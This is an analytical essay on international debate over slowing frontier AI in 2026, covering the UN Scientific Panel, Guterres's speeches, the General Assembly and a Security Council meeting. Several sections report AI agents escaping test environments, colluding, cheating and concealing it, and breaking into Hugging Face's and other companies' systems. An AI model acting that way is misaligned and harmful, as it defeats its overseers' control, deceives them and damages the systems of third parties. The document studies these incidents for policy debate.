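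The Panel's duty not to prescribe policy explains why it did not recommend a pause, but not why it left the subject out. It did assess other policies. For example, it wrote that banning children from all access to generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and health care and would not protect adults. It could have assessed a pause or a compute cap in the same way.

They also used the phrase "is needed" for investment in underserved languages, legal incentives for safer products and more sustained dialogue between governments and developers. They suggested discounted access to models for developers in poorer countries, and thought that coalitions of countries might have to pool data, money and computing power to develop AI at all. Despite the rule against prescription, they fairly openly supported spreading AI development, but did not mention restraining it even as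 an option.

Lack of time and the search for consensus among 40 people may both be part of the reason. The members also conceded that evidence on whether governance instruments work "remains thin". They plan a brief on that subject, which could include an assessment of development limits. The first full report is due in 2027.

### "Too timid": the reporters' objection

Several journalists at the launch thought the UN experts were doing too little. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why they had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. He said the question was a practical one, because the American government had just withdrawn two Anthropic models and then restored them the previous night. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role.

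A reporter from the AFP news agency objected that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also spent years explaining the science, and "it didn't work". Bengio replied that when people mix facts and preferences, "the truth gets distorted". People who had watched governments argue over the climate panel's summaries had advised the AI experts to keep the two apart. He added that members could campaign as individuals, as he and Ressa do. Ressa said that avoiding prescriptions made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

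This is a sound defence of having no recommendations. A report that called for a pause would have given the United States, which voted against the Panel in February, an easy reason to dismiss it. But the climate panel publishes long assessments of ways to cut emissions without telling governments which to choose, and the Scientific Panel could likewise study the effects of limits on AI development without recommending any.

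Guterres, who spoke before the co-chairs and left before the questions, was freer to urge action. "Do not wait," he told governments, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He argued that governments and the public will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules. He did not specify the rules, and his only concrete promise was a set of proposals to help countries build their capacity to deal with AI and "share in its rewards".

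### The Geneva dialogue

Ressa had told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where states would take part. Bengio likewise described the Dialogue as the body with a political mandate to seek agreement on policy. Both were optimistic, because governments had authorised the first Dialogue to produce only a summary by its co-chairs.

At the opening of the Dialogue, held on 6 and 7 July, Guterres spoke in favour of common methods for evaluating and verifying AI's risks, and of a pledge on child safety. Common methods belong to the second of the five positions, tests and reporting, but most stronger measures also depend on them, because nobody can enforce a conditional halt without agreement on how to recognise the danger sign.

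The child safety pledge responded to harm that had already happened. The Scientific Panel had cited an estimate that images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South had been turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also described court cases over the suicides of young people who used chatbots. Governments that disagree about extinction risk can agree on protecting children, which makes this a promising subject for a first meeting. Such protections would change how companies design and offer their products, but companies would still be free to train more capable models.

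Governments' own questions concerned access to AI. Bengio recalled that when he and Ressa met member states in New York on 19 June, many asked about the AI divide, the concentration of power and their own sovereignty. They asked because AI is concentrated in two countries. According to the Panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share 10%. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

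These figures could support either access or restraint. A government with no frontier company might want help to build one, or might want the few existing companies to slow down. At the launch, Bengio said that if AI reaches a plateau soon, other countries will catch up, but if it keeps growing exponentially, the gap between "the haves and the have-nots" will probably widen. This implies that a slowdown at the frontier could help equality as well as safety, though Bengio did not make that argument himself.

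Before the meeting, an Italian reporter had asked how the co-chairs would prevent "another unenforced framework". The Geneva meeting had no means to do so. The co-chairs do not have to consult governments on common understandings until the next Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. By METR's faster measure, the length of task AI agents can complete would roughly quadruple in the ten months between the meetings. The experts had written that existing AI forums were "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and had called a continuous UN platform "one promising option".

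### The September brief on agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, two days before Bengio briefed the Security Council. The brief concerns events at OpenAI between May and July 2026. Agents undergoing cybersecurity training and evaluation got around restrictions meant to contain them, communicated with each other when they should have been separate, cheated and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. The Panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research.

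Bengio summarised the conclusion in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). He said researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from three conditions: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

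The distinction is useful because each condition suggests a different remedy:

- Better security would change the environment. The Panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson.
- Better training methods would change the goal. The members' graver concern was that current methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it.
- A limit on development would restrict the capability. The members found that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they do.

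If poor security was the main cause of the incident, companies could continue to train larger models behind stronger barriers. The case for limiting development is stronger if training produces goals that nobody chose and capability helps agents defeat barriers. All three conditions were present, so the incident cannot show which was the main cause. It does show that damage can begin during training and evaluation, before a ban on harmful uses by customers or a licence required only for release would take effect.

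Unlike the July report, the brief gives both sides of the dispute about catastrophe. It says that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that there is no reliable estimate of the likelihood. The Panel wrote that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable agents. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a phrase that brings the subject closer to the Security Council's work.

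The experts again issued no recommendations, but they reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, praised other high-risk sectors for their incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. She did not mention that regulators must certify an airliner and license a nuclear plant before either may operate, which is the feature of those industries closest to a limit on development. Lu also said, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which helps explain why Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) presented the findings as a call for action.

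### Was the brief too alarmist?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the experts had attributed a company's failures to something mysterious inside its model. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They argued that harmful shortcuts become the logical route when agents have a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and few enforced rules. They would hold the company liable without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. They also criticised the Panel as opaque.

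Part of this dispute is about words. Researchers call a system misaligned when its training rewards behaviour other than what its makers wanted, which is close to what the three critics describe. The brief also attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. Tucker and colleagues quote this passage and consider it inadequate.

The critics' objection to humanlike language is stronger. The Panel wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group, but this inference relies on text the agents produced. The critics answer that such text shows only what output was plausible given the training data and the context. The Panel itself had warned in July that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached its output. The agents' actions on the two companies' systems are much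 firmer evidence than their written accounts of those actions.

Liability has a practical advantage over limits on development, because a government can impose it without believing that AI might end humanity. It would also restrain companies that expected to pay for accidents. But the experts noted that courts would struggle to establish causes and decide what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for a single firm to cover. Such losses could bankrupt the company responsible before it had compensated the victims, and damages cannot undo irreversible harm. A government that takes the risk of such a disaster seriously would need rules that apply before a company trains or runs the system.

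## Guterres and the General Assembly on slowing AI, September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face. By mid-September the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly asking for slower development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. Until then, companies had tended to want governments to control AI quickly without slowing its development.

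Pacing is milder than a pause because training continues. A company that had planned to use ten times as much training compute next year might instead use three times as much. A government rule holding every company to that rate would still limit development, much like the yearly growth limit OpenAI suggested in 2023.

Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from calls to slow AI on 16 September, saying that every AI company must make sure its own technology is safe. President Trump said that week that the threat of AI destroying humanity was "a hoax" and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "sick conspiracy", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026).

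### The press conference of 16 September

Guterres met reporters six days before world leaders gathered in New York and devoted nearly half of his remarks to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), a story from the UN's news service. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports most of what he said about slowing AI.

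Guterres noted that a growing number of the people building AI were sounding the alarm, and that some wanted a pause while many wanted guardrails. He himself called for guardrails ("We need guardrails to build trust") but not for a pause. He said that "we cannot afford to ignore" the builders' concerns, which is a weaker claim than saying they are correct.

Guterres put the responsibility on governments, whose first duty is to protect their citizens, "including from AI threats". He said national action and global coordination were both essential. In June 2023 he had expected codes of conduct to cover most of AI.

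Guterres then said, in Xinhua's paraphrase, that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" will not address the problem. The table explains the three defects with invented examples.

| Defect | Example | Possible cure |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | One company stops training and its rivals carry on | The other leading companies and their governments join |
| Unverifiable | A company announces a stop but keeps training in a data centre that no outsider may enter | Auditors, meters on chips or cloud companies' records |
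| Unevenly applied | One country stops all training runs above 10^26 operations, while another exempts its army | The same definition and exemptions for everyone |

Isolation matters because a company that stops alone delays frontier AI very little. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months. The rival catches up after three months and keeps going, so the pause delays the frontier by three months at most and leaves the cautious company behind. If the rival is also less careful, the pause may have made things worse.

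Nuclear history partly supports Guterres's warning that a flawed pause probably won't last. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. France, which had not joined them, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. But the three countries negotiated during their nearly three years without tests, and in 1963 they signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground, which were the hardest to detect. A flawed pause can still help governments reach a better agreement.

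His next remark was the closest he came to discussing a conditional halt. "If we believe AI development should slow when risks become too great," he said, "we need more than good intentions." The remark concerns the development of AI rather than its use, and it treats excessive risk as the trigger for a slowdown. But it starts with "if", and Guterres did not say whether he believed that development should slow, or how anyone would know that the risks had become too great.

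He then asked for "a shared understanding" of how to advance safe and responsible development, while identifying when more powerful systems "may require stronger safeguards, or additional measures". He listed the additional measures separately from the safeguards, so he presumably meant something else by them. Because the request followed a remark about slowing development, a slowdown is the obvious candidate. But such wording lets a diplomat keep a pause on the agenda without having to defend one, since a government could also satisfy it with extra testing or a telephone line between regulators.

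### "Runaway" and "existential"

Guterres also said that the world faced "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and "the intolerable deepening of inequalities". In his main statements of 2023, he had used "existential" about AI only when attributing the word to other people. This time he used it himself, though loosely. The word cannot simply mean a risk of extinction here, because the list includes inequality, which is not going to end the human species.

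"Runaway" is just as ambiguous. It could describe a system that has escaped human control, but Guterres had used the word for speed in his July speech in Geneva. In the UN's text of the speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that AI was "advancing at runaway speed" and that companies were deploying it faster than anyone, including its builders, could keep up with. If he meant the same thing in September, the threat was the pace itself, and slower development would reduce it directly. If he meant escape, a government might respond by improving containment without slowing development.

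A reporter asked whether the coming week would be the perfect time for a summit on curbing AI. Guterres said there was no time to prepare one properly, but that a serious international summit with governments, companies, scientists and civil society present would make "full sense at the right moment". Meanwhile, he wanted the countries with "the highest capacity in the frontiers of AI" to talk to one another, share what they know and agree on a few guardrails. Otherwise, he warned, a race to the bottom could one day lead to "a gigantic disaster at global level".

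His request that a few countries go first is mostly consistent with his objection to isolated pauses, because AI is so concentrated. According to the Scientific Panel's July figures, the United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so a pause that both observed would cover nearly all of the frontier.

### Did he reject pauses or ask for better ones?

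Guterres's remark on pauses could mean either that he rejected them or that he asked for coordinated, verifiable ones.

Guterres's record supports the first reading. When asked about a pause in 2023, he called it an interesting idea that would not solve the problem, and "will not address the problem" means nearly the same thing. He also could easily have said that he wanted a verified, worldwide pause, but he did not.

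It is unclear whether Guterres dismissed all voluntary pauses or only those that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. Xinhua's wording, "voluntary pauses that are isolated", supports the narrower reading, but Xinhua was paraphrasing, so the word "that" may be the reporter's. The UN's news service, also paraphrasing, was closer to the narrower reading. It reported that voluntary pauses would not work "if they are isolated", meaning limited to only a few countries.

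The second reading, that Guterres was objecting to uncoordinated pauses, is more plausible. If he thought all pauses were useless, he would have no reason to list three faults that negotiators could correct, or to go straight on to what people need "if" they believe that development should slow. According to AsiaOne's story, he was referring to Amodei's proposal that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown. An objection to uncoordinated pauses doesn't apply to that proposal, and even gives a reason to prefer it.

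Still, the second reading goes too far if it treats him as an advocate of a pause. Guterres named conditions that a pause would have to meet, which is different from saying that such a pause would work or that governments should start one. The fairest summary is that he told governments how to slow AI down but left them to decide whether to do it.

Even that was a change from 2023, because Guterres now treated slowing down as an option governments should prepare for. On the five-position scale, he discussed the fourth position (licensing, or a slowdown when a danger sign appears) without calling for it. His conditions also made an immediate pause harder to defend, since no hardware that would satisfy rival states was ready. A government opposed to a pause could quote him accurately and insist on perfect verification first.

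### The address of 22 September

Guterres was a little bolder in his last address to the General Assembly. He urged leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and called for extra protection against its risks, according to Geo News' *UN chief calls for AI curbs, end to wars* (2026), a Reuters story. He also asked them to work towards "a multilateral AI risk management framework" with "credible and independent oversight".

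Guterres said that "pacing" should be part of the next phase of work on AI, according to Moyo. The word was Amodei's, and Guterres applied it to the speed of development without an "if". His statement is the strongest support for a slowdown among those he made that month. But he asked leaders only to advance the conditions for pacing, so a government could comply by funding research on verification or agreeing on common tests while its companies trained as fast as they liked.

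A risk management framework would limit development only if it included a rule for stopping. Such frameworks typically tell an organisation to identify and measure its risks, decide which are acceptable and act on the rest. Guterres's phrase is broad enough that governments could agree, for example, that a company must suspend training when a model passes a certain score on a test of its ability to hack into power stations, or just that the company must write a report.

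Elsewhere in the speech, he told the Assembly that "the danger is not technology" but "capability without oversight" and "decision-making without transparency". On this view, a very capable system is acceptable with proper oversight. That is consistent with inspection and licensing but hard to reconcile with a compute cap, which limits capability however good the oversight is. The view also assumes that overseers could control these systems, which the Scientific Panel had said nobody could guarantee.

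Guterres was much firmer about the uses of AI than about its development, for which he used only verbs like "advance" and "work towards". He said children "must never become the test subjects for unregulated systems" and nobody must surrender life-and-death decisions to machines. He thought countries should already agree clearly on both points.

Guterres compared the task with the Cold War, when rivals set up ways to reduce misunderstandings, manage escalation and prevent catastrophe. The comparison suits countries that distrust each other, but the superpowers made both agreements to exchange information, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, and agreements to limit weapons, such as the 1972 treaty restricting missile defences. His request that leading countries share information on safety risks and cooperate on testing resembles the hotline agreement, whereas "pacing" would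 be a limit, like the 1972 treaty.

### The General Debate

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the week's General Debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to a UN count cited in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September, during that week, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, and the Security Council met to discuss frontier AI.

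The count measures attention to AI rather than agreement about it, since it includes both leaders who wanted a treaty and leaders who wanted more chips. Some of the best-known leaders took different positions in their speeches, as reported in China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, though he promised to watch it closely. He also said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and explained that he preferred that name because the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake.

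If Trump is right that the winner takes everything, no country should slow down alone, and Guterres had said much the same. Countries could still agree to slow down together, provided each could verify that the others were doing so. Trump rejected the only kind of arrangement that would make this possible between governments. His argument also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will control it; without that control, building it first would not make a country the winner.

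President Emmanuel Macron of France said that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that countries must be able to audit the models they use and not "depend on a handful of private actors". He acknowledged that a race to develop frontier AI was already under way and said that France meant to take part. His call for audits is a demand for tests, the second of the five positions, and France's entry into the race would make it harder to slow.

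Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, came closest to criticising the AI race itself. He accused a few technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of going around the UN and its Scientific Panel. He thought that failing to address the regulation of AI and big technology companies would be "an unforgivable historical omission". Such regulation could include a limit on development, but it could equally mean rules on data, competition or online content. President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea worried more that AI would deepen inequality, and announced a global AI hub to apply the technology to problems such as climate change and hunger.

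Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, a column for the news site Semafor, that the White House and its allies are nearly alone in insisting that American AI development must accelerate without ground rules from governments. Gold writes that even Xi Jinping's position contrasts with Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is". The column is persuasive about ground rules, but the United States was less isolated on speed. Macron was joining the race, Lee was trying to spread AI's benefits, and many developing countries wanted more AI sooner.

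### The call for an oversight body

On 21 September, the day before the debate opened, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI, according to Hallas (2026) in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*. The United States and other major powers did not join. Hallas notes that the call echoed Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global AI body.

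Guterres had said in 2023 that only member states could create such an agency, so a request from twenty of them was the sort of initiative he had been waiting for. They are about a tenth of the UN's members, however, and "oversight" is as elastic as "guardrails". Three very different bodies could carry the name:

- an office that collects incident reports and compares safety tests, which would leave development alone;
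- an inspectorate like the IAEA, which would check whatever promises states had made;
- a regulator that could refuse permission for a training run, which would limit development directly.

The twenty could set up any of the three by treaty among themselves, but only the first would be much use without the United States and China. Even if every other country joined, inspectors would reach only about 10% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. A regulator would have the same gap and would miss most frontier training.

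The coalition would have some leverage because its members could bar companies from selling a model in their countries unless the developer had accepted inspection. Losing the German and Canadian markets would cost an AI company real money. But the company could still train models for its American customers or its own use, and the US government might retaliate with tariffs. This approach would therefore only require a licence to release models, which is a weak limit on developing them.

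Supporters could also go through the General Assembly, where there is no veto. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the Scientific Panel, told Stokel-Walker that states may introduce resolutions at any time, but he did not expect the executives' calls to change anything material at the UN in the short run. The Assembly will next review the Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2027 or 2028, which he saw as the only time it could give them more power. He called persuading the US government and its allies to value the UN's role "an extremely uphill task".

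Oweke also criticised the companies, saying they had urged governments to band together on AI safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed it. Taking part in such discussions is a fair test of how serious their calls to slow down were. A company that wants a coordinated slowdown could, for example, open a data centre to trial inspections without waiting for a treaty. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, said the power to slow AI lay with "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them".

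### The American and Chinese arrangement on incidents

The United States and China were also discussing AI with each other. Xi skipped the General Assembly but made a state visit to the United States that week. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a notification mechanism on AI safety for Trump and Xi to consider at their summit. Geo News reported that it would cover AI-related incidents with national security implications. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation was calling the outcome "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

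A duty to notify would be useful in a crisis. If an AI agent escaped from a Californian company and started to disable equipment in a Chinese port, officials in Beijing would have to guess within hours whether the American government had attacked them. A prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation, and might include details that help Chinese engineers shut the agent out. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, promising to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

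Notification belongs to the second position, with tests and incident reports, because it does not limit development. A company could keep training the model that caused the incident. The scope Bessent described is also narrow. An agent that deceives its testers inside a company's own data centre may be the best available warning of a loss of control, but a government could decide that it has no bearing on national security and notify no one.

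The notification arrangement could still lead to further agreement on AI. The 1971 agreement came eight months before the first treaties limiting nuclear arms, but the superpowers had been negotiating those treaties since 1969. There was no comparable negotiation on AI, so the precedent is only partly encouraging. Incident reports would at least give both governments the same evidence about when a system had become dangerous, which is what Guterres wanted them to agree on. The proposal is also somewhat at odds with Trump's talk of a hoax. He had dismissed the threat of extinction, not every AI accident, but his administration evidently thought accidents could be serious enough to tell a rival about.

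### A deadline for the next Secretary-General

At the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged member states to develop within a year the multilateral framework on AI risk he had requested, and to establish independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also called for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Testing and incident reporting are milder measures than the pacing he had raised in September.

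The summit's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She also wanted all countries to be free to develop, test and use AI as they chose, and participants proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. These two demands are compatible if the limits apply only to frontier models, since a shared Caribbean pool would have far less computing power than any seriously proposed cap would allow.

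The year Guterres gave governments ends in November 2027, almost eleven months after he leaves office. As of early December 2026, the Security Council had not recommended any of the eight candidates to succeed him, according to AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth straw poll with eleven votes in favour and four against, the Greek news site Enikos reported in *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett tied for second.

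Grynspan's eleven votes would be more than the nine needed for a recommendation, so her most likely obstacle is a veto. One of the four votes against her may have come from a permanent member. Massoud (2026) notes in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the Charter does not provide for a failure to agree. With no successor chosen, governments could not plan around the next Secretary-General's position on AI.

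The selection process discourages candidates for Secretary-General from taking bold positions on slowing AI. The United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General* says they must publish a vision statement and answer questions in public. They must then avoid a US veto. A candidate who campaigned for a binding slowdown would be asking for support from an American president who had just told the Assembly that he would not rein in AI.

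## The Security Council on loss of control over AI, September and November 2026

On 23 September 2026, the day after Guterres urged the General Assembly to prepare for slower AI development, the Security Council met to discuss whether people could lose control of AI systems. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting.

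### Why France called the meeting

Barrot later explained the decision in an essay, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that serious accidents had happened that summer even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to secure their models better. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July to steal the answers to an exercise. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to spread malicious code under false identities.

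Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. That is an average of one action every 25 seconds, which leaves a human supervisor very little time to judge each one.

Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments had heard about every incident. As the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed an intrusion by an OpenAI agent that had happened in June, three months earlier, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). That delay supports Barrot's view. Australia might have learned of the intrusion much sooner under a duty to report such incidents within days, provided that OpenAI had noticed it.

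France also gave a legal reason for the Council to take up the subject. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, knowledge with peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This is a strong argument about misuse, because the Council already requires states to keep chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It does not cover the events of July, when nobody was trying to build a weapon. France could have cited the Council's 2014 decision on Ebola for those events, since Ebola was a threat that crossed borders without anyone intending it.

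### What the four briefers proposed

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, spoke first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, joined by video. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) covers most of their proposals. Stanciuc's report on the meeting includes Bengio's call for licensing, and a second report, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026), includes Altman's rule about training.

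| Briefer | Proposal | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Licensing of frontier AI | Limits it |
| Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them | Measures it |
| Bengio | International agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Steers research but sets no ceiling |
| Altman | No training of a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control | Limits it, if companies comply |
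| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Measures it |
| Altman | Fast incident reports, and secure channels among governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts | Measures it |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Limits a use |
| Amodei | Systems that let states evaluate frontier models and verify commitments | Measures it, and would help enforce any limit |
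| Amodei | Common global tests for loss of control and misuse, with notification of incidents that matter to global security | Measures it |
| Delangue | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces | Measures it |
| Delangue | Wider use of open-source AI | Spreads it |

Altman's rule on training is stricter than what company heads usually ask for, because it applies before a model exists. He also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Even a 0.1% chance of everyone alive dying would amount to about eight million deaths on average. But taken literally, zero tolerance would end frontier training now, since the Scientific Panel had found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

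Requiring a "strong case" is less strict than requiring a guarantee, and how much less depends on who judges the case. The operator of a British nuclear plant has to present a written safety case to a regulator who can reject it. Altman wanted standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, but the reports of his speech mention no outsider who could reject a case. If there were one, his rule would become the licensing that Bengio wanted.

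Bengio's proposal would matter most if companies needed the licence before training, since the July break-in happened before any release.

Amodei pledged that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that each system it released was safe. Both his company and Altman's had released new models in the week since their first calls to "pace the frontier", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Each may have judged its model safe, so the releases don't prove that either company broke its word, but nobody outside the companies can tell. Amodei told the Council that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company".

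Bengio rejected the idea that competition forces companies to hurry. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, but the result of the companies' own choices. He recalled that they had said they would slow down if they could, and added, "They can." Altman largely conceded the point, saying that OpenAI did not believe it was in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and that it had slowed unilaterally before and would do so again.

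So companies have a choice, but a company that slows down alone may only let a rival catch up, as Guterres had warned a week earlier. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have faced an American antitrust lawsuit that raises the question of collusion over safety, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026). A government could remove that obstacle by exempting safety agreements or ordering the slowdown itself. Unless governments also act, Bengio's argument works better as a criticism of companies than as a plan.

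The speakers also disagreed about which dangers to fear. Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Altman named concentration of power and loss of control as the main dangers, and Amodei named misuse and loss of control. Loss of control was the only danger all three named. These differences affect the choice of remedy, because a licence that only rich companies could afford might reduce the risk of losing control while concentrating power further. Altman said standards should not entrench the companies that already lead.

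Delangue thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He objected to science-fiction imagery and to describing AI as if it were human, saying this could frighten the public and should not drive decisions. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said. His engineers had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones.

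His experience is a good reason to avoid clumsy restrictions that stop defenders from using models, but it is not a reason to oppose checking a system before training. Delangue also has a commercial interest in openness, since Hugging Face hosts open models. His demand for traces is useful whatever one thinks of open source. A trace records each step an agent takes, including its commands and their results. If OpenAI had to share the traces from July, other companies could search their own systems for the same pattern of intrusion. Someone would first have to remove passwords and details of unrepaired flaws so that the traces did not help attackers.

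### France, Britain, China, Russia and the elected members

Barrot said the speed of AI development must keep in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Read strictly, this means companies should slow down whenever understanding falls behind, which is the principle of a conditional halt. But he named no test for when that has happened. He asked states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and build a global mechanism for governing AI. President Macron had said that week that France meant to take part in the frontier race. The two positions are compatible, since a country trying to catch up gains if the leaders slow down.

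Britain's foreign secretary said governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent, and must prepare better for accidents. He added that people will get AI's great benefits only if regulation is in place. Britain had told the Council a year earlier that resilience was the only way forward, so this statement was a move toward rules for companies. Its requests still belonged to the second of the five positions (common tests, standards and incident reports).

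China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted countries to agree soon on a broadly supported global framework, with the UN as the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua's Chinese summary of his speech, he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's "endogenous and derivative" risks. Endogenous risks arise from the technology itself and presumably include loss of control. Fu also asked that tech companies submit to public oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

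Much of Fu's speech targeted American policy. He criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and pressure on countries to choose sides, saying incompatible standards would themselves endanger security. He defended each country's right to choose its AI products, encouraged open source, and said AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. In 2023 his predecessor had asked for the ability to "press the pause button". Fu's published remarks contain no such phrase, so in 2026 China asked for more governance but not a slowdown. He also invited countries to join a body China had initiated, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Critics could ask how the UN can be the main channel if China is also building its own organisation.

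Russia's deputy representative said that reducing AI's risks meant, first of all, keeping humans in control of what AI does. He said each state should decide on those controls for itself, so Russia accepted the meeting's aim but not an international rule to achieve it. He also said international dialogue should be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus. Consensus gives every participant a veto, including countries with no AI industry.

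Among the elected members, Liberia made the broadest claim for the Council's authority. Its representative, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said that any technology affecting "war-fighting, sovereignty, and geopolitical stability" was within the Council's purview. That definition would also cover satellites, shipping and oil drilling, so it does little to show what the Council should do about AI in particular. He also warned against waiting for a total collapse before organising a collective defence, and against both over-regulating and under-regulating AI.

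Before the meeting, Denmark and Greece, along with France, had supported a statement made on 31 December 2025 by Slovenia, which was then leaving the Council. The four countries recognised that AI could transform peace and security but acknowledged significant risks from its irresponsible use, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. They spoke only for themselves, and concern about "irresponsible use" does not cover how companies build AI.

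### The American case and the answers to it

Michael Kratsios of the White House again spoke for the United States. In 2025 he had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. This time he mainly warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that the rapid progress of frontier AI was no reason to pause.

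Put together with what President Trump had said that week and earlier, the American case has four parts:

1. Fast progress is not in itself a danger, so it does not justify a pause.
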